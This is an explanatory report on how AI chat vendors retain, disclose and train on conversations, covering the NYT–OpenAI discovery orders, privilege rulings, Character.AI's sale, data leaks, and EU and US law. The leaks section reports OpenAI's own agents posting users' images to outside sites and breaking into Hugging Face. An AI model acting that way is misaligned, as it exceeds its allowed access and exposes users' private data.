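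Reports differ widely on how many chats OpenAI had. According to National Law Review, the sample of 20 million chats was 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion. Speakers at a January 2025 hearing referred to "many, many billions" of retained conversations. In a later court filing, the publishers accused OpenAI of compressing "tens of billions" of consumer logs, which would make the sample at most 0.2% of the total. The figures may cover different periods or count different things. The first, for example, could cover only the two years from which the sample came. None is precise enough for a ChatGPT user to work out the odds that one of their chats was in the sample.

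### How the judges weighed privacy

OpenAI argued that almost all the conversations were irrelevant to the case. In a letter of 12 November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, it warned of a "dangerous precedent" and said that courts don't let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

Wang thought the unrelated chats were relevant too. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts applying it consider the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. Chats that contain no news articles can still show what people use ChatGPT for. If OpenAI had handed over only the matches, the publishers could have counted the copied articles but couldn't have compared them with ordinary use.

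The judge relied on three protections for users: the sample was much smaller than the publishers had asked for, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers' lawyers could do with the chats. She later refused to reconsider, observing that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million chats, which made little sense if it had never meant to produce them.

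OpenAI appealed to Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that by then it had also been ordered to give the same chats to the authors who had brought a related class action. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

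OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people on a wiretapped phone, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. Under this reasoning, a vendor's routine storage of chats can support an order to disclose them. Stein also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

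Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit. OpenAI complains that both Judge Wang and the Times relied on this agreement.

The comparison with Gmail is a good argument against handing over named accounts, but it is weaker against a de-identified sample that only a limited group can inspect. The better the de-identification works, the weaker the argument becomes. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objects that researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. The study of 1.2 million user messages described earlier supports this concern, because people mostly revealed themselves through context, which a filter for names can miss.

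OpenAI's first delivery of the chats, on 15 December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the discovery period ended.

After the January ruling, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warned in ABA Journal that chats may end up in court "regardless of your privacy settings". This is too strong for the sample of 20 million chats, which did not include temporary chats or chats that users had deleted before OpenAI drew it. The warning fits the preservation order better, because that order overrode users' deletions.

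### What has happened since January 2026

In late January the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee testifying for the company, and learned that OpenAI already had two other collections of de-identified ChatGPT conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had put together the larger one by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal study of how often its models repeated copyrighted text.

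On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these 88 million chats as well. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI added a filter that blocks the repetition of protected books and articles, so they could show what ChatGPT did without it. The parties left the privacy safeguards to a confidential settlement conference, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

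OpenAI made the larger collection of de-identified copies of chats for its own tests in 2023, and three years later a court could order the company to disclose it. Deleting an original chat in the meantime might not have affected the copy.

The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, asked Wang on 9 July to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They accuse it of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, even after the preservation order, and of claiming it could not search its logs when it already had tools to do so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs contained substantial copying.

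According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI replaced more than a million chats in the sample because it had deleted the ones originally chosen, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers put this at 10% of the sample, though the figures visible in the public version of the motion add up to about 9%. They also report that in May 2026 OpenAI told them the 78 million chats had been available since April 2025 on a computer the publishers were using to inspect its training data. If so, OpenAI spent months resisting the release of chats that the publishers could already have read.

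These are one side's accusations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of Monaco's testimony. The date of each deletion also matters, because OpenAI's general duty to save deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, before it delivered the sample. Still, Wang told the parties in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with the May order. The Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports OpenAI's reply that it would keep defending its users' privacy.

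If OpenAI made the deletions that the publishers call destruction of evidence, some users benefited, because OpenAI had promised to delete their conversations when they pressed the delete button.

OpenAI's timeline of the case listed no ruling on the motion as of late November, though it mostly lists rulings in OpenAI's favour. On 4 September both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, for its request, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news on the web. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

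### Police and prosecutors

In the United States, police generally need a search warrant to get the contents of a person's conversations from a vendor. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts. The investigators asked OpenAI who had written them.

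Police usually ask for the records of a known suspect. Here investigators had the words and asked the vendor to identify the person who wrote them. A vendor can do this only if it has stored the text in a form it can connect to an account. In this case the investigators identified their suspect from what he had told the agent.

Forbes also reported that, by OpenAI's count, governments made 71 requests for user information or content in the second half of 2024, and the company disclosed data from 132 accounts. The numbers have probably grown since, because ChatGPT now has many more users. The copyright case still covered far more conversations than these requests, though without names attached.

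Vendors themselves also report users. OpenAI sends suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. According to OpenAI, the reports may include information about the user and the victim as well as the material, and the center passes them to law enforcement. Wired counted about 75,000 such reports from OpenAI in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier. Several reports can concern the same user or image, so these figures are not counts of people.

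Vendors have more discretion over threats of violence. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that if its systems detect a user planning to hurt others, human reviewers look at the conversation and may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed how hard it is to decide when to report a user's conversations to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, and that employees had discussed telling the police. The company decided at the time that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, and contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting. A lower threshold might have prompted a warning, but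 it would also send the police the conversations of more people who were writing fiction, or were angry and never meant to hurt anyone.

### Are chats with an AI legally privileged?

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from courts and prosecutors when their purpose is to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether either rule covers chats with an AI.

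Bradley Heppner, the defendant in the fraud case *United States v. Heppner*, used Claude to write reports about his possible defence after he learned that he was under investigation. The FBI found the reports when it searched his home. His lawyers asked the court to keep them from prosecutors, but Judge Jed Rakoff, who sits in the same New York court as Stein, refused.

Rakoff rejected attorney–client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The work-product doctrine did not protect the reports either, since the lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff left open whether the result would be different if a lawyer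 had told a client to use the tool.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, a woman representing herself used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit, and the company she was suing wanted the records. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to produce them. He treated her use of ChatGPT as work product and regarded AI programs as tools, not people.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Telling an outsider about legal advice usually ends attorney–client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to. Typing something into ChatGPT doesn't give it to the opponent. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for his reports. The courts still disagree on whether someone with a lawyer can create protected work product alone, and neither decision binds other courts.

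If the clinic manager used a personal Claude account to ask whether the clinic was at fault in the patient's complaint, a court that followed Judge Rakoff might let the patient's lawyers read the answer. The clinic would have a better argument for keeping it private if its lawyer had asked for the analysis and the manager had used a business plan whose contract requires confidentiality. Zero data retention would support its claim that the conversation was confidential, but would not protect a copy on the manager's laptop. Prosecutors got Heppner's documents from his home and needed nothing from Anthropic.

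### The sale of Character.AI

Stored conversations can also change hands when a vendor fails. People talk to fictional companions on Character.AI, often about intimate subjects. The company, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy", October 2026).

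A bankrupt company sells its assets to pay its debts, and a record of what millions of people told their AI companions could be among the most valuable. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's "42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats" (November 2026).

Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million in early December, in "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction". Section 363 of US bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets with a court's approval. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, but that it will not transfer the accounts or data of people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

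Excluding minors covers the most sensitive group, but how well it works depends on how accurately Character.AI knows its users' ages. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could be in the data the buyer receives.

The sale would transfer adult users' chats to a company they did not choose to trust. But if the buyer continues the service, a ban on transferring the chats would prevent users from carrying on their conversations. The court could instead require the buyer to keep the old privacy promises and let users delete their data before the transfer. Users who don't want to rely on that can delete their chats or account while the sale awaits approval, although a deletion request may not reach copies that the company has already detached from the account.

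### Leaks and their causes

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI traced this to a fault in redis-py, an open-source library that it used to fetch user data from a cache. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in a shared connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. A change that OpenAI made to its servers that morning caused a surge of cancelled requests.

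A fault in ChatGPT could make the first message of a new conversation appear in another person's history. OpenAI found that the fault might also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and an outsider could have changed the data as well as read it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Other people may have found it first, because DeepSeek's popularity had just surged and Wiz found the database quickly with ordinary scanning.

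In July 2025, ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google searches. Users had created public links to share them, and some had ticked a box that made the chat "discoverable" without understanding that search engines could then list it. Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats, some with details of users' mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. The next month, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button published them without warning users that they could appear in search results.

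In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure visits to its website for API customers. The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and API account ID numbers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. According to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*, OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing emails that might use these details to seem convincing. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Zero data retention did not protect customers from this breach because it does not cover records of who visits a website.

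On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had taken images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The company identified 53 cases. The links were unlisted, so people would have needed the address to see an image.

*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) explains that the agents apparently got the images from data OpenAI had stored in anonymised form to train its models. The leak was possible because the agents could both read the training data and send files to outside websites. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' behaviour after some of them broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July.

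Only people who had not opted out of training were affected, so business customers were safe unless an administrator had opted in. Opting out kept people's images out of an internal store that the agents could reach, a privacy benefit that had little to do with what a model might memorise.

The number of images is small but may not be the full total. OpenAI expected its review to take months, and *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused training. In September, OpenAI was still trying to get some of the images taken down and declined to say whether they showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. If any did, removing the account name would have done little to protect those people, because a face can identify someone.

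### Which events would shorter retention have prevented?

Shorter retention helps most when outsiders gain access to conversations months or years after they took place, as in lawsuits and bankruptcies. It does little when a fault exposes recent data. The table sets out what would have happened if each vendor had deleted conversations, including its own copies, after 30 days.

| Event | Would a 30-day limit have prevented it? |
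|---|---|
| Preservation order, 2025 | No. The order suspended deletion |
| Production of 20 million chats | Partly. Most chats from before the lawsuit would have been gone |
| Production of 88 million chats | Mostly, if the limit had covered de-identified copies |
| Warrant for a ChatGPT user's data | Only if police had arrived after the chats expired |
| Heppner's documents | No. The FBI found them in his home |
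| Character.AI's sale | Mostly. Only the latest month of chats would have been left to sell |
| ChatGPT cache fault, 2023 | No. It exposed data in active use, though users would have had fewer old titles to reveal |
| DeepSeek's open database | No. The logs that Wiz found went back only about three weeks |
| Shared chats in search results | Only if the public links had expired too |
| Mixpanel breach | No. The stolen data contained no conversations |
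| Images posted by OpenAI's agents | Unknown. OpenAI has not said how old the images were |

The 20 million chats are the hardest case to judge. US law requires a company to stop routinely deleting relevant evidence once it is sued or should expect to be. A 30-day limit would have removed most of the chats from the year before the Times sued in December 2023. The publishers and OpenAI are still fighting over, among other things, whether the limit could lawfully have removed the following year's chats.

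The protection would have made the service worse for Character.AI's users, who did not sign up for a companion that forgets everything after a month. The clinic has less to lose from a short limit, since it already keeps the patient's letter and the final reply in its own files. It can delete the manager's chat as soon as the reply is finished, before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

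## What does the law require of vendors that store or train on conversations?

In Europe, a vendor needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, including training on it. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, so regulators there mostly hold vendors to their own promises. Both systems probably allow an opt-out default for new chats if the vendor gives clear notice. Training on old chats, which users wrote under earlier promises, is much harder to justify.

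### Legal grounds for training in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across the European Union, and the United Kingdom kept a very similar version after leaving. A vendor can process a user's question to answer it because its contract with the user requires an answer. Answering doesn't require training on the question, so for training the vendor has to rely on either consent or what the GDPR calls a legitimate interest.

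Under EU law, consent must be an active choice. In a 2019 case about the lottery website Planet49, the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count. A vendor that turns training on by default therefore has to rely on legitimate interest.

National regulators agree on a common reading of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should test a claim of legitimate interest for an AI model. The vendor first has to name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. The Board gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, so most vendors should meet this requirement. The vendor then has to show that the training is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would work as well. A vendor that could improve its model as much with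 artificial chats would fail this test. Finally, the regulator weighs the vendor's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data the vendor uses.

That balance depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The Board does not accept a passage in a privacy policy as proof that users expected training. Regulators also consider how private the data is, whether it concerns children, and whether the people in it deal directly with the vendor. Chats are usually more revealing than public posts, which counts against the vendor. However, a vendor can easily tell its own users what it plans.

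If users' interests would otherwise outweigh the vendor's, the vendor can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The European Data Protection Board's examples include replacing real names with invented ones, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts.

The GDPR's ordinary right to object is weaker than an opt-out switch that requires no explanation. Under Article 21, people must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the vendor can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

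The right to object and the training opt-out do little for someone who appears in another person's chat. If a clinic manager pastes a patient's letter into a personal account, the patient receives no notice and, having no account, has no setting to turn off. The patient could object, but would first have to learn that the vendor had the letter.

The letter also contains health information, which the GDPR bans vendors from using without explicit consent or another listed exception. Legitimate interest is not on the list. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that this ban can cover a whole mixed collection of data if the company cannot separate the sensitive items when it collects them. Millions of chats are such a collection, and this is probably the weakest point in vendors' legal position in Europe. The EDPB did not resolve it in its opinion.

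The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 slightly changed the UK GDPR by listing some "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, that need no balancing against the individual's rights. The list does not include AI training, but it might help a vendor that reports a dangerous user to the police.

### Limits on storage

Under the GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, but the company must tell people how long it will keep their data or how it decides. Each purpose needs its own justification, so a vendor that keeps conversations for 30 days to detect misuse cannot use that reason to store them for five years for training.

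These duties still apply to a chat that has been detached from its user's ID if someone could work out who wrote it. They can also apply to a trained model, which the EDPB regards as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a model has memorised a patient's letter, the vendor may still be storing personal data after deleting every copy of the chat.

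### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed them. The investigation began with press reports of a fault in March 2023 that showed some users other people's chat titles, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of that breach and of having no system to check users' ages.

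On 18 March 2026 the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. When the Garante opened its case on 26 January 2024, OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February, and the Garante issued its decision that November.

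The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February, and sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion to hold that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already reached a final decision. She did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the court did not decide whether the company had a legal ground for training.

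*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the judge's reasoning unpersuasive, warns of an enforcement gap for the period when a company launches a product, and suggests that the question could reach the Court of Justice. The gap may be smaller than the title implies, since under the judge's reasoning the Irish regulator should have received the case, and other national regulators had already sent it their files on OpenAI. But a company under investigation could still gain time by opening an office in another country.

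The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and none still in force. That count leaves out the 5 million euro fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Companies without an EU base can't use the one-stop shop. Early in 2025, the Garante restricted two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

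### The Irish regulator, Meta and X

Many large US technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of these cases. It has mainly used negotiation and court undertakings.

In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train on European adults' public posts after the Commission asked it to. The Commission then requested the EDPB opinion. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, a longer notice period and a simpler objection form, and its training data also included people's questions to its AI assistant. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused, accepting in urgent proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

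X started training its Grok model on European users' public posts in May 2024, about two months before it offered them an opt-out. That August the Commission took the company to the Irish High Court, and X agreed not to use the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

The comparison suggests that regulators care a lot about whether people can refuse before training starts. But both cases mainly concerned public posts, so it is unclear how well they apply to private chats, where users expect much more confidentiality.

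### Proposed changes to EU law

As of December 2026, the EU is still debating whether to add rules on AI training to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. According to a Council of the EU paper, the proposed Article 88c would clarify when companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object.

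The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, however, it had agreed a position that includes a similar provision, Article 88bis. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as simplification.

Critics and supporters disagree on what the provision would do. noyb, the privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including chats people wrote decades ago. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, but noyb's worry has some basis, since vendors could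 argue in each case that lawmakers had already decided the balance in favour of AI.

The Council's text appears weaker than the Commission's on opting out. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, while the Council's text refers to the ordinary right, which has conditions. Vendors could keep offering training opt-outs, but the law would not clearly require them to.

Companies could also keep sensitive data that ended up in training material incidentally. They would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A May draft would have excluded data collected through prompts from this exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Cornelißen does not list that exclusion among the October provisions. If the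 Council dropped the exclusion, a vendor would find it easier to defend training on a chat that contains a patient's letter.

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, welcomes the codification because legal uncertainty has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could bring that uncertainty back.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI provision. Both could be right, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

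The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only when Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects that in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), and the political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Until the Council and Parliament agree, vendors have to meet the current rules.

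### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

In February 2024 the FTC warned that it might be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms to allow AI training on people's data. The agency objected in particular to changes that a company applied to data it already held and announced only by editing its terms or privacy policy.

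The FTC's warning was a blog post, which is not legally binding, but it drew on earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC brought a complaint against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar complaint against the genetic testing company 1Health. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's view.

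The FTC has also made companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms it had developed from data collected from children without their parents' permission.

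Deletion orders matter because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. European regulators can both fine a company and order it to erase a model, but the EDPB wants them to consider whether retraining or erasing part of the data would be enough. The FTC has not ordered the deletion of a model the size of ChatGPT's. Deleting a photo app's facial recognition affects the public very little, but deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be hard to call a proportionate response to a few unlawfully used chats. A regulator would more likely require the vendor to leave the data out of its next model.

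The FTC has since focused more on children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect young users of companion chatbots and what they do with the conversations. The orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's revised children's privacy rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, requires services to get separate parental consent before they disclose the data of a child under 13 to another company for AI training. It also bars them from keeping such children's data indefinitely.

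### State laws and private lawsuits

About twenty states have general privacy laws. California requires companies to tell people how long they intend to keep each kind of personal information, and to get consent for uses that people would not reasonably expect. Since 2025 its law has also covered personal information stored in AI systems that can output it. Connecticut has required companies since July 2026 to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. These laws mostly leave enforcement to state officials, so users who want to sue usually need another legal basis.

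Many lawsuits over these practices rely on older wiretapping laws. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Google, whose AI had assisted customer service agents during phone calls. California law generally bars an outsider from listening to a call without everyone's consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies receiving the calls. The judge ruled that Google could count as an outsider if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as training models, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have required evidence of actual use, so the result may depend on the court.

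Evidence is a problem for these plaintiffs. In January 2025 a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company for allegedly letting others train AI on private messages, then withdrew the case within days after LinkedIn showed that it had not done so. In August 2025 a man sued Otter.ai, a transcription service, alleging that it recorded meetings and trained on them without the consent of everyone present. Like the patient in the clinic's letter, he was not a customer.

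### An opt-out default with a deadline

Suppose a vendor has promised not to train on chats. On 1 March it emails its users to say that from 1 April it will train on all their chats, old and new, unless they turn off a setting that is on by default.

| | EU and UK | FTC | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before training starts, with the right to object set out clearly and separately | Prominent notice, not just edited terms | An updated notice before the new use |
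| Consent for new chats | Not needed if the vendor passes the three-step test | Probably not needed after clear notice | Needed if users would not reasonably expect training |
| Old chats | The new purpose must be compatible with the original one | Active consent, judging by past settlements | The earlier promise makes training hard to defend as expected |

The month's notice would help the vendor everywhere, because people could refuse before training began. The old chats are its biggest problem because users wrote them after reading a promise not to train, which is strong evidence of what they expected. The GDPR has a separate test for reusing data for a new purpose, and the EDPB did not settle how that test applies to AI models. A cautious vendor would exclude old chats, as Anthropic largely did in 2025.

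Even that doesn't resolve the problem of chats that a user resumes after the change, because one new question can bring the older messages into training. Explaining this in the pop-up would strengthen the vendor's case, but no regulator or court has settled whether a preset switch is enough.

Users who never open the email pose a similar problem. Silence cannot count as consent in Europe, though the vendor might still rely on legitimate interest if it made a serious effort to reach its users. Vendors can avoid most of this problem by requiring users to answer before they continue using the service, as Anthropic did.

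Users' expectations can also change. If most chat services train on conversations by default, vendors can argue that users now expect it, and each company that adopts that default makes the argument easier for the next.

### What this means for business customers

A business that buys a hosted model usually remains the controller of the personal data it sends. A clinic that sends patients' letters to the model, for example, needs its own legal ground for doing so and has to tell patients which kinds of companies receive their data. It cannot pass these duties to the vendor.

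Vendors offer data processing agreements because of Article 28 of the GDPR. The vendor must follow the clinic's instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get authorisation for subcontractors, and help the clinic answer patients who ask for access or deletion. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the clinic chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. It must also let the clinic check that it complies.

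A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the clinic joins a vendor's data-sharing programme, it is therefore giving patients' data to another controller, and would struggle to find a legal ground for sharing health information this way. An employee who uses a personal account creates the same problem by accident, because no Article 28 contract covers the letter.

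The vendor's role is less clear when it keeps conversations for safety reasons. A vendor that keeps flagged conversations for two years to enforce its own rules seems to be acting for its own purpose, even if the contract describes this storage as part of the service. The clinic should know which role the vendor claims, because that role determines whom a patient can ask to delete the data.

The EDPB also expects a business that deploys another company's model to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The business should look more closely where the risks to people are higher, but it need not inspect the training data. It should take into account any finding against the developer by a regulator or court. The Rome judgment overturned the best-known such finding.

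US state laws generally require a similar contract. California's rules let a service provider use a customer's data internally to improve the service it provides to that customer, but not to perform services for others. Training a model that serves every customer arguably does both, so a business should prohibit training in the contract rather than rely on the state's rules to prevent it. The business also has to keep its own promises. If the clinic tells patients that it never shares their letters and then sends those letters to a vendor, the FTC or a state could treat the clinic's statement as deceptive, even if the vendor follows its contract.

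## What does an organisation risk, and what reduces the risk?

Staff who use personal accounts for work probably put an organisation at more risk than anything a vendor does under a business contract. The organisation has no agreement with the vendor for those accounts, and the vendor may store what staff type and train on it. Vendors may also change their terms, and suppliers may add AI to their products. Some executives also fear that a vendor could learn a customer's business and then compete with it. Giving staff business accounts is a cheap way to reduce the risk from personal ones. An organisation can avoid AI vendors altogether by running a model on its own machines, but this requires skilled people and usually means using a less capable model.

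### Staff who use personal accounts

In spring 2023, soon after Samsung allowed staff in its chip business to use ChatGPT, engineers pasted confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting into it. Samsung then banned such tools on company devices. Other companies introduced bans after similar incidents, but their staff kept using the tools, according to *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* (2026).

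Security companies call this habit shadow AI and measure it by monitoring the traffic that leaves work computers. Netskope, which sells software for controlling that traffic, published one of the largest such measurements in its *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026). The report used anonymised data from millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026).

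The average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month in which someone sent sensitive data to an AI application, more than double the number a year earlier. The quarter of organisations with the most incidents recorded 2,100 a month. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that regulated data, such as health or financial records, made up 54% of the incidents. Among people who used generative AI at work, 47% used personal accounts, some alongside a company account.

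The number of incidents rose much more slowly than use. The average organisation's prompts grew sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks*. If both increases cover the same year, the share of prompts that caused an incident fell by more than half. Employees may have become more careful or started using AI for more routine work. Dividing 223 incidents by 18,000 prompts gives about one incident for every 80 prompts, but this is only a rough guide because Netskope may count prompts and incidents differently.

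Verizon found more use of personal accounts in its 2026 study of data breaches. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites Verizon's findings that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, with or without permission, and that 67% of users do so through accounts that don't belong to the company. If the second figure describes the same people as the first, about 30% of employees use such accounts. Current Analysis' *Verizon DBIR* (2026) treats the whole 45% as unapproved use, which overstates the problem.

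Netskope's 47% may be lower than Verizon's 67% partly because Netskope's customers have already bought software to control AI use. Netskope also profits when companies worry about shadow AI, though its finding that reliance on personal accounts has declined does not help its sales.

The type of data matters as much as the amount. Verizon found that employees submitted source code more often than anything else. Current Analysis reports that 3% submitted research and technical documents. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in attempts to upload sensitive data. That figure may include attempts that security software blocked, so it is a better measure of what employees tried to upload than of what vendors received.

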